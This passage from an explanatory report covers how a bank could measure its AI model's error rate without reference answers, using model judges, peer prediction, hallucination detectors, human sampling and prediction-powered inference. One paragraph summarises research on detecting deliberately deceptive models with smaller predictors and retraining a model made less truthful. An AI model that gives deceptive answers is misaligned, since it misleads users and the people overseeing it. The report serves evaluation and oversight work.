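These figures may exaggerate how often models share errors, because benchmark answer keys contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the study will count their agreement as a shared error. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, which would lead people to choose the same wrong answer too. Neither explanation makes it safe for the bank to treat models as independent, because customers' questions can also have tempting wrong answers.

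### What a majority vote adds

Shared errors limit the value of voting. In the three-model example, a majority vote is right on 90.2% of claims if errors are independent, barely better than model 1 alone, at 90%. When models 1 and 2 share errors, the vote is right on 88.2%, and the proportion of unanimous verdicts that are wrong rises from 1.2% to 3.8%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result with real judges. On 92 errors that a specialised grading model made on a health benchmark, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with 28% if their errors had been independent. Their middle verdict never beat the most accurate single judge and was up to 12.8 percentage points worse. This comparison favours the single judge, which was picked using the same labelled data. A bank without labels wouldn't know which judge was best,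 so a vote could still protect it from choosing a bad one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human ratings better than one large judge.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, a recent warning from education, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read 100 excerpts and diagnose why pupils made mistakes in mathematics lessons. Each model chose among five kinds of difficulty or replied that there was too little information. Two researchers labelled the same excerpts independently, then settled their differences without seeing the models' labels.

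| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Between pairs of models | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Between each model and the human consensus | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Between the models' majority vote and the human consensus | 0.57 |
| Between the two researchers before discussion | 0.59 |

The models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the human consensus, and voting did not help. A newer Gemini model with maximum reasoning reached only 0.59. The models' most common mistake was labeling a pupil's reply as a conceptual misunderstanding. In one excerpt, a pupil's reply broke off mid-calculation. The researchers decided that there was too little evidence to judge, but all three models classified it as a conceptual misunderstanding.

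The human consensus may have been wrong in some cases. The two researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts, which the team had deliberately chosen to include difficult cases. Deciding what a pupil misunderstood also takes more interpretation than checking a fee. But each model used the "too little information" label for only 9% or 10% of excerpts, compared with 21% in the human consensus. The same tendency to judge without enough evidence could easily affect the bank, so it should test whether its judges reply "can't tell" when the relevant document is missing.

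Agreement may still help to compare systems, even if it can't show that an answer is correct. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) compared labels from four language models with those from a small "student" model, which assigned each text to the category of the most similar labelled examples. Each language model was generally more accurate on datasets where it agreed more with the student, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. Choosing the language model that agreed most with the student identified the most accurate one on six of ten datasets. However, the choice was Gemini 1.5 Flash every time, so always picking Gemini would have done equally well. The student also needed labels for 5% of the data.

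### Peer prediction

Economists developed peer prediction to reward people for honest opinions that nobody can verify. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed paying a reviewer according to how well the review helps predict another reviewer's report. Paying only for agreement wouldn't work, because reviewers could earn the full reward by all praising everything.

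Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a simple score for people who each judge many yes-or-no questions. Applied to two models, it is

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims.

The second term measures how often the models would agree if neither model's answers depended on the claims. For models 1 and 2 in the independent example, the score is 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24. Two models that always reply "true" get 1 − 1 = 0.

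Written answers rarely match word for word, so newer methods use a language model as the predictor. It estimates the probability of model B's answer twice, once without model A's answer and once after reading it. Model A's score is

score = ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

Suppose a customer asks how much notice a savings account requires, and B answers "30 days". The predictor gives B's answer a probability of 10% without A's answer as input and 40% with it, so A scores ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. If A had only made a vague remark about terms and conditions, the probability would hardly have changed and A would have scored about 0.

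The method assumes that the truth is the main thing the models' answers have in common. It also needs models that don't coordinate their answers and, for the yes-or-no version, enough similar questions to estimate the second term. If all the models' answers draw on the old information sheet, "£85,000" predicts the others' answers very well and earns a high score. The true answer, "£120,000", scores worse. If models share a habit, such as rejecting any claim with an exact date, their answers can also predict each other whether or not they are accurate.

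*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu et al., 2024) tested a related method on reviews of scientific papers. It scored each review by how much information the review gave about another review of the same paper. These scores matched human ratings about as well as a GPT-4o judge's scores did, and were harder to raise by rewording or lengthening a review.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer prediction on models with up to 405 billion parameters, including some that gave deceptive answers. Ordinary model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the predictor. A small predictor can succeed because the method doesn't require it to have the right answer, only to estimate whether one answer makes another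 more likely. The paper also used peer prediction scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made less truthful, and this recovered most of the lost truthfulness.

These results are encouraging for questions too hard for any available judge, but they depend on the deceptive models not all telling the same falsehood. Peer prediction also ranks answers or models without giving an error rate. The bank could use it to compare two candidate assistants, with peers that have different training and search different documents. A higher score would be a reason to prefer one candidate, but it wouldn't show whether that candidate gives 100 or 1,000 wrong answers a week.

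## How well the detectors do when they are tested

Most of the detectors described so far work without labels, but researchers need labels to measure how accurate the detectors are. They test them on benchmark answers that a person or program has labelled right or wrong. The detector scores these answers without access to the labels or reference answers.

Researchers usually report AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, but the bank would use only one. A more practical measure is precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, when the detector flags a fixed number of answers, such as the 500 that staff have time to read. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still do poorly on this measure. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 that falsely flags 4% of right answers catches only about 27%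 of wrong ones. To catch 70% at the same false-flag rate, it would need an AUROC of about 0.95.

### What recent comparisons found

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, June 2026) tested detectors that can run on a laptop. It used 2,000 test cases for each of three tasks from HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT was prompted to write false answers. The best detector combined text similarity with an entailment classifier. Its AUROC was 0.87 on question answering, 0.75 on dialogue and 0.57 on summaries.

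The poor result on summaries was largely due to how the test was set up. The classifier read only the first 800 characters of each document, and the median document had about 3,500. Splitting the documents into chunks and comparing every summary sentence with every chunk raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.68, but required about twenty times as many comparisons.

In *BEACON* (June 2026), Bera, Ali and colleagues trained a classifier on 31 signals from Mistral-7B's answers to seven sets of questions. The classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.81 over five runs, with a best of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. Unlike semantic entropy, it needed thousands of labelled answers for training.

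The AUROC of 0.81 probably overstates how useful the classifier would be. When the team trained and tested it within one question set at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 and averaged 0.63. The share of wrong answers varied from 27% to 85% across the sets, so a score that only identified the set would reach about 0.78 on the pooled answers. This may not explain the whole gap, because the team rescaled the signals within each set, which makes the sets harder to recognise, and the single-set classifiers had less training data. The 0.63 is the better guide for the bank, which needs to separate right from wrong answers on the same topic.

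*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The best method, asking the model to rate its own claims, had an AUROC of 0.69. Cherif judged that three detectors, including semantic entropy, gave higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, and reversed their scores before reporting the results. A user without labels would not know to reverse them.

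Results for single combinations of detector, model and question set ranged from 0.31 to 0.92, but each combination had only 50 answers. The highest result came from a question set on which the four models together gave 14 correct answers, so much of the range is probably due to chance.

The table shows how much the results for semantic entropy vary. It includes *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025), which is mainly about labels.

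| Study | Models that wrote the answers | Questions | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Six open models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Five sets, averaged | 0.79 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Three sets, averaged | 0.76 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Mistral 7B | The same three sets | 0.71 |
| Bera and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Seven sets, pooled | 0.60 |
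| Cherif | Four models, 1.5 to 3 billion parameters | Three sets, pooled | 0.47 (0.53 after reversal) |

In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks are built, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argued that a detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector. Benchmarks differ in where their errors come from, which kinds of error they distinguish, and whether they label answers, claims or phrases. The score also depends on the scoring rule. In one experiment, the researchers compared one person's marking of false phrases with a wider marking that combined other people's. Where the first marking lay entirely inside the second, it scored 0.03 under a rule that required identical boundaries and 0.60 under one that counted shared characters.

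### Why the same method can do well or badly

Errors written on purpose are easier to detect than errors that models make on their own. On HaluEval's question-answering task, Faujdar and Kadvani got an AUROC of 0.82 just by counting the words each answer shared with the source. They treated more overlap as a sign of falsehood, because ChatGPT's deliberately false answers tended to share more words with the source than the true ones did. At the bank, the same rule would flag answers that follow the price list closely.

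In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval. The same kind of classifier scored 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on the team's own TRIVIA+, two benchmarks of natural errors. A model judge with no training for the task scored 0.62 and 0.69 on the same two benchmarks.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six benchmarks. Four put both the true and the false answer in the prompt, and a simple comparison of wording had an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these, HaluEval. On the two benchmarks with freely written answers, detectors trained without correctness labels did little better than guessing. Two probes trained on labelled answers reached about 0.91 on one of these, but no detector clearly beat guessing on the other, RAGTruth.

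These detectors mostly use a model's internal states or compare its samples, but on RAGTruth a detector that reads the source passages can do better. In the test by Chen's team, the untrained judge flagged 86% of RAGTruth's unsupported answers, and 48% of the answers it flagged were unsupported. The bank's assistant also works from passages, so checking its answers against documents looks more promising than measuring its uncertainty. This checking is harder when the documents are long. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 was 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. The trained classifier's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

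A detector's accuracy also depends on the subject of the questions, as the tests of probes on biomedical questions showed. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compared several measures of a model's internal states. The measures that worked best on mathematics were not the best on history, and one measure responded strongly to incoherent text, which need not be false. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), a detector trained on questions about code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

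Differences in procedure could explain some of these contradictions. To remove those differences, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts, labelling method and scoring. Results still depended on the task and on the model that generated the answers. The highest scores came from detectors with access to a model's internal states, but this access did not reliably improve results.

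A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on customers' questions, which aren't chosen for having short, known answers. The bank needs to label some of its own assistant's answers and test the detector on those. If 6% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about 18 wrong ones. If the detector catches 13 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 72%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 90%. The bank could narrow this interval by adding answers that staff know to be wrong, though errors that staff notice may be easier to detect than the rest.

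### When the labels are wrong

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from the labels. Many papers on detectors label answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

An answer that scores below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "£10 a month", the wrong answer "£12 a month" shares two words with it and scores 4/6, or 0.67, so it counts as right. A correct 20-word answer that contains the whole reference scores 6/23, or 0.26, and counts as wrong.

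Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o-mini as a judge scored 0.72 against their verdicts and ROUGE-L scored 0.14. They deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the difference would be smaller on a random sample.

The team then scored several detectors with both kinds of label. On Mistral's answers to real Google queries, a detector based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with the judge's labels. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9% because it divides by the lower score, but the drop is 31% of the original score. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73, and its average score on Llama's answers hardly changed.

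Answer length explains some of the inflated scores. Every answer longer than 100 tokens fell below the ROUGE-L threshold, whether or not it was true, so a detector that responds to length appears to find errors. Repeating the sentences in the answers, which changes no facts, raised one AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96.

Length also helped identify wrong answers when the judge's labels were used, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. The bank should include length in any test of a detector, because a method that needs extra model calls is difficult to justify if it hardly beats length.

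Valjakka and colleagues found that the ROUGE-L thresholds that best matched their human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below those in common use. Even with thresholds tuned on similar answers, agreement with the human labels was only 0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.81 between two people.

Model judges agreed better with the human labels, but only with suitable instructions. Under the strict instruction that led GPT-5.4 to flag many correct answers, its agreement with the human labels was 0.02 to 0.31, compared with 0.69 to 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.7. Under the more lenient instruction, both models scored between 0.62 and 0.78. A detector paper that reports only that a language model labelled the answers therefore omits which model and instruction were used, and both can change its results.

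Detectors also score higher when the labels come from a model that resembles them. Chen and colleagues gave a judge three worked examples and compared its verdicts with labels from the same judge without the examples. The verdicts matched those labels 93% of the time, but they matched human labels 74% of the time. If the bank tested its grader against labels from a similar model, the grader's score would be inflated in the same way.

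Human labeling also requires care, especially when the source is long. After two rounds of training, individual annotators on TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Each sentence therefore received up to six verdicts.

### When most answers are right

Test sets usually contain a large share of wrong answers, often about half. At the bank, wrong answers are rare, so false flags make up a larger share of all flags.

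Suppose 6% of the assistant's 10,000 answers in a bad week are wrong. The detector catches 70% of the wrong answers and falsely flags 4% of the right ones. It then flags 420 of the 600 wrong answers and misses the other 180. It also flags 376 of the 9,400 right answers, so about 47% of its 796 flags are false.

The detector is still useful. Staff need about 133 hours to check the 796 flagged answers at ten minutes each, and they find 420 errors. If they checked 796 randomly chosen answers instead, they would find about 48.

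The next table keeps the detector the same and changes only the share of answers that are wrong.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 200 | 95% |
| 6% | 420 | 376 | 53% |
| 4% | 280 | 384 | 42% |
| 1% | 70 | 396 | 15% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% precision from a balanced test, and about half the flags at the bank would still be false. Precision also falls as the assistant improves, and staff who see mostly false flags may stop reading them carefully.

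The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds that a flag is correct = odds that an answer is wrong × (sensitivity / false-flag rate).

In the example with a 6% error rate, the odds that a flagged answer is wrong are (6/94) × (70/4), or about 1.1 to 1. A detector with an AUROC of 0.79, which catches only 27% of errors at the same false-flag rate, would make 162 correct flags and 376 false ones in 10,000 answers, so its precision would be 30%.

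*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports that a detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets in which at least 82% of the items were of the kind it was meant to detect. On a third dataset, where the share was 10.5%, its precision was 18.3%, compared with the 17.7% predicted from the three rates.

*HALLMARK* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tools that look for false citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations are false, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. Even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each false citation it caught. According to the paper, the tools rank in the same order whatever the share of false citations. That is true as long as each tool's sensitivity and false-flag rate stay the same on new material, which the bank would have to check with its own answers.

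## Using a small human-checked sample to estimate the error rate

Suppose again that 6% of the assistant's answers in a bad week are wrong, and that the detector catches 70% of them and falsely flags 4% of the right ones. It flags about 8% of the week's 10,000 answers. Running the detector on a million more answers would give the bank a very precise estimate of the flagged share, but that share would still be about two percentage points above the error rate. The bank can't measure this gap from unlabelled answers, because it can't tell from them how many flags are false or how many errors the detector missed.

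Staff can measure the gap by checking 400 randomly chosen answers and comparing their verdicts with the detector's. The average difference estimates how far off the detector's count is for the whole week. Staff can use the same verdicts to correct any other automatic score, such as semantic entropy or a model judge's grade. The bank doesn't need to know why a score is off, for example whether a judge favours its own answers. Zhang and Martinez point out that the correction's validity depends on how the sample was drawn, not on assumptions about how the model errs.

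### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection. A program numbers the week's answers and picks 400 at random. Using the first 400 answers on Monday could bias the estimate, because customers may ask different questions at the weekend. Using answers that led to complaints would make the estimated error rate too high, because they contain more errors than the rest.

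To include enough answers on rare topics, the bank can use stratified sampling, as Sudjianto and colleagues do for test questions. It samples each group of answers separately and then weights the results:

error rate = Σ (group's share of all answers × share of its checked answers that are wrong).

The bank can also group answers by the detector's verdict instead of by topic. Suppose staff check 100 flagged and 300 unflagged answers.

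| Group | Share of all answers | Checked | Wrong | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8% | 100 | 53 | 8% × 53% = 4.24% |
| Unflagged | 92% | 300 | 6 | 92% × 2% = 1.84% |

The estimated error rate is 6.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.4% to 7.7%. A simple random sample of 400 with 24 wrong answers would give 6%, with an interval of 3.7% to 8.3%. The stratified sample gives a narrower interval because it includes more flagged answers. About half of flagged answers are wrong, so checking only a few would give an imprecise estimate of their error rate. Without the weights, the 59 errors staff found in 400 answers would wrongly give an estimate of 15%.

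### How many answers to check

For a simple random sample of n answers with a share p wrong, the 95% confidence interval extends on each side by about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With an error rate of 6% and ten minutes per answer, the cost rises quickly as the margin shrinks.

| Margin | Answers to check | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 percentage points | 241 | 40 |
| ±2 percentage points | 542 | 90 |
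| ±1 percentage point | 2,167 | 361 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. The total number of answers hardly matters, so a bank with a million answers a week would need about the same sample as one with 10,000.

The formula is unreliable when a sample contains only a few errors, and when there are none it wrongly gives a margin of zero. As with the test questions before launch, the bank can still calculate an upper 95% bound. For 300 checks without an error, the bound is about 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately the same bound when no errors are found. The bound rises to about 1.6% with one error in 300 and about 2.1% with two.

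### Two reviewers and a third

Each reviewer should look up the facts in the bank's records and reach a verdict without seeing the detector's score. A reviewer who knows that the detector passed an answer may check it less carefully, which would make the detector seem more accurate than it is. Reviewers also need a written definition of "wrong", the date of the answer, and permission to reply "can't tell".

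Having two people check each answer independently doubles the work but shows how reliable their verdicts are. For example, two reviewers could each check all 400 answers in the simple random sample.

| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: wrong** | 18 | 6 |
| **First reviewer: right** | 6 | 370 |

They agree on 388 answers, or 97%. This sounds excellent, but two people who each marked 6% of answers wrong at random would agree on 88.7% (0.06² + 0.94²). Cohen's kappa allows for this:

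kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.97 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.73.

A third reviewer then settles the 12 disputed answers. Suppose this reviewer finds that six of them are wrong, three from each of the first two reviewers' lists. The total is then 24 errors, of which the first two reviewers found 21 each. In the benchmark that Zhang and Martinez used, at least two annotators labelled each item and a third settled disagreements.

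Adjudication doesn't help with errors that both reviewers missed, but the bank can estimate their number. The second reviewer caught 18 of the 21 errors the first reviewer found, so each seems to miss about 14%. If they miss errors independently, together they miss about 2% of errors, or half an error in this sample. The assumption fails if both reviewers rely on the same outdated information sheet, because then they will approve the same wrong answers.

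### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a far larger human review without reference answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June. The questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from real audience searches. The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers.

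The journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions. They rated each point "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead a reader. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

The study's best-known figure, 45%, is the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind, not the error rate the bank needs. The most common problem was sourcing, such as citing a page that did not support the claim, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20%. A different assistant does worst when only accuracy problems are counted. The last column of the table uses the study's counts for general accuracy, which exclude the separate question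 on quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with a significant factual inaccuracy.

The journalists received detailed written and video briefings, and project teams rechecked every significant issue for evidence and correct classification. The recheck removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors that a journalist missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The method section doesn't describe a second, independent rating of each answer, which would have shown how often two journalists agree.

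The effective sample is also smaller than 2,709, because all the answers respond to the same 30 questions. Excluding sourcing problems, significant issues affected 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% on whether Trump was starting a trade war. The 45% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points if the answers are treated as independent, but 30 different questions could easily have changed it by more.

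The BBC had run a first round on its own, published in February 2025. Between that round and the later one with 22 broadcasters, the share of answers that the BBC rated as having a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Part of this fall may come from easier questions. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant the organisers had to fix the questions earlier, so fewer questions were about rapidly developing stories, which assistants are known to struggle with.

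The EBU said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Companies have since replaced the models behind these assistants, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

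In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a more recent human review, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Unlike the EBU's journalists, they had benchmark answers, which they had written in advance. Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

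### What reviewers miss

Breeden argues that people are poorly suited to watching a system that rarely fails. He cites a review by Parasuraman of studies of air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance, in which people detected fewer problems the longer they watched. A heavy workload made the decline worse. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Breeden cites one study that found this in newly trained airport screeners and another that found it in people who inspect nuclear weapons parts.

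He adds that people come to trust a system that is usually right and stop examining its output closely. His evidence for this is weaker, consisting of an insurer's web page about medical software and a newspaper report about Tesla's driver assistance. None of his examples involves checking facts. The bank's reviewers should be less prone to inattention than X-ray screeners, because they spend ten minutes looking up a fee while a screener judges an image in seconds. But after 50 correct answers in a row, a reviewer may still start to skim.

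When reviewers miss errors, the estimated error rate is too low. If they catch only 80% of the wrong answers, an error rate of 6% will appear to be 4.8%. The bank can measure the reviewers' sensitivity, the share of wrong answers they catch, by secretly adding 50 answers with known errors to their work. If they find 40, their sensitivity is 80%, and dividing 4.8% by 0.8 gives the true 6%, provided that they rarely mark right answers as wrong. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, because obvious mistakes would lead the bank to overestimate the reviewers' sensitivity.

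### Screening first, with random checks on the rest

Breeden concludes that a second language model should screen the assistant's messages and pass only questionable ones to people. His case is strong when the goal is to find and correct errors. With the bank's detector, reviewers would see about 800 flagged answers a week, more than half of which would be wrong. Errors would no longer be rare in their work, which should reduce the problems he describes.

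But if reviewers see only flagged answers, they learn nothing about the other 9,200, about 180 of which are wrong in the example. Suppose the deposit limit changes and the assistant gives 300 more wrong answers that the detector doesn't flag. The flagged share stays at 8%, reviewers see no difference, and the bank reports no change while the true error rate rises from 6% to 9%. Breeden expects such monitors to quantify the assistant's accuracy, but they can't do so reliably without checks on unflagged answers.

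Checking a modest random sample of the unflagged answers solves this. If staff check 300 a week, which takes 50 hours, they should find about six errors in a normal week. The 300 new wrong answers would add about ten more to that count. If staff already read all the flagged answers, as Breeden proposes, they know how many errors that group contains, so sampling adds uncertainty only for the unflagged group. The margin of error on the overall error rate is then about 1.5 percentage points.

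The bank should shuffle the flagged and unflagged answers together and hide the detector's verdicts so that reviewers can't defer to them. In the stratified sample of 400, reviewers would find an error in about one answer in seven, compared with one in 17 in a simple random sample, so errors would be common enough to hold their attention.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

In some weeks the bank may have no time for human checks. If it knows the detector's sensitivity and false-flag rate from earlier ones, it can still correct the flagged share. Rearranging the earlier formula for the flagged share gives

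error rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. With 8% of answers flagged, a sensitivity of 70% and a false-flag rate of 4%,

error rate = (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.70 − 0.04) = 0.061, or 6.1%.

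The result depends heavily on the false-flag rate. Most answers are right, so each extra percentage point in that rate adds almost a percentage point to the flagged share.

| Sensitivity | False-flag rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 4% | 7.1% |
| 80% | 4% | 5.3% |
| 70% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 70% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 70% | 8% | 0% |

The bank has to estimate these rates from human checks too. If the detector falsely flagged 15 of the 376 correct answers in the sample of 400, its estimated false-flag rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected error rate between 3.1% and 8.8%, a wider range than the 400 checks give directly. The correction adds no information to the labels, but it lets the bank reuse old ones, assuming the detector still makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates.

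This assumption can fail when customers' questions change. Suppose the bank launches a mortgage and the flagged share rises to 10%. With the old rates, the corrected error rate is 9.1%. But if mortgage terms have raised the detector's false-flag rate to 6%, the corrected error rate is 6.3%, and the assistant is hardly less accurate than before. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate and offers a stratified version for judges whose accuracy varies by type of output. To use the stratified version, the bank would need separate rates for mortgages and overdrafts, each estimated from its own labels.

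### Prediction-powered inference

If the bank has checks from the same week, it can combine them with the detector's verdicts on all the other answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. They had in mind scientists with a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions, and the simplest version has long existed in survey sampling as the difference estimator. The estimate is

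judge's average on the unchecked answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the checked answers,

where a verdict is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right".

In the simple random sample of 400, suppose the detector flagged 17 of the 24 wrong answers and 15 of the 376 right ones. It missed seven errors and raised 15 false flags, so it overstated the sample's error rate by (15 − 7)/400, or 2 percentage points. The detector flagged 8% of the 9,600 unchecked answers, so the corrected estimate of the error rate is 8% − 2% = 6%.

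The 95% interval extends on each side by

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N),

with n checked and N unchecked answers. The interval is valid however bad the judge is, as long as the checked answers are a random sample and the bank did not use them to tune the judge. A bad judge only makes the interval wider.

With the bank's numbers, the margin of error is 2.35 percentage points, compared with 2.33 for the 400 checks alone, so the detector's 9,600 extra verdicts don't make the estimate more precise. This is because the detector made 22 mistakes on the 400 checked answers, nearly as many as the assistant's 24, which makes its error rate almost as hard to estimate as the assistant's.

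A tuned version, which Angelopoulos and other colleagues published later in 2023, gives the judge less weight:

estimate = share wrong among checked answers + λ × (flagged share of unchecked answers − flagged share of checked answers).

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. The best value is

λ = covariance of human and judge verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts),

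which is 0.49 here. Suppose chance had put 40 flagged answers in the sample instead of 32. The sample would then probably contain too many wrong answers as well, so the estimate should come down. The plain version would subtract the full excess of two percentage points, which is too much because only about half the flags are correct. The tuned version subtracts about one.

With 32 flagged answers in the sample, the tuned estimate is still 6%, but its variance is a third lower and its margin of error falls to 1.9 percentage points. The 400 checks now give the precision of about 600, which saves 33 hours of staff time.

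### How much a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any such method can achieve. They consider yes-or-no verdicts and a simple random sample. If ρ is the correlation between the human's and the judge's verdicts, no unbiased method can make the checked sample worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its real size, however many unchecked answers the judge grades. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit as the number of unchecked answers grows. In the bank's example ρ² is 0.34, so the limit is 1.5.

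They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is wrong at least as often as the model it grades, but no more than half the time, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. For example, suppose the assistant gets 600 of 10,000 answers wrong and the judge also makes 600 mistakes. At best, the judge catches every wrong answer and falsely flags 600 right ones. Half its flags are then false, ρ² is 0.47, and 400 human checks combined with the judge are worth at most about 750 checks without it. If some of the judge's 600 mistakes are missed errors instead, the checks are worth less.

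High agreement with people does not get around the limit. Staff mark 6% of the answers wrong, so a judge that approves every answer agrees with them on 94% but saves no labels. High agreement also doesn't guarantee an accurate raw count of errors, because missed errors and false flags may not cancel out. A judge with 94.5% agreement could report an error rate anywhere from 0.5% to 11.5%.

In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving factor for several judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. The factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but it still stayed below two when the judge and the graded model were about equally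 good. In earlier studies they review, the gain was rarely above 50%, about what the bank gets.

The proof does not rule out larger savings when checking an answer is much easier than writing it. A judge given the correct entry from the price list has this advantage over an assistant that must first find the right passage. If the judge caught 90% of wrong answers and falsely flagged 0.5% of right ones, the 400 checks would be as informative as about 1,900 without it. The proof also does not cover better sampling. The 100 flagged and 300 unflagged answers give about as narrow an interval as 800 answers drawn at random. The bank will therefore probably gain more from giving the judge access to its records and choosing which answers to check than from a more elaborate formula.

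### Deciding whether to release

Suppose the 10,000 answers came from a new version of the assistant, which the bank ran on last week's questions without showing customers the answers. The bank has found that its telephone staff get 7% of answers wrong and has decided in advance that the new version must not do worse. The estimate of 6% is below this limit, but if the bank released every version with an estimate below 7%, it would release about half of those whose true error rate is exactly 7%, and some with a higher one.

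The safer rule is to release only if the upper 95% bound on the error rate is below the limit. Because this bound is one-sided, the multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96.

| Checks | Estimated error rate | Approximate upper 95% bound |
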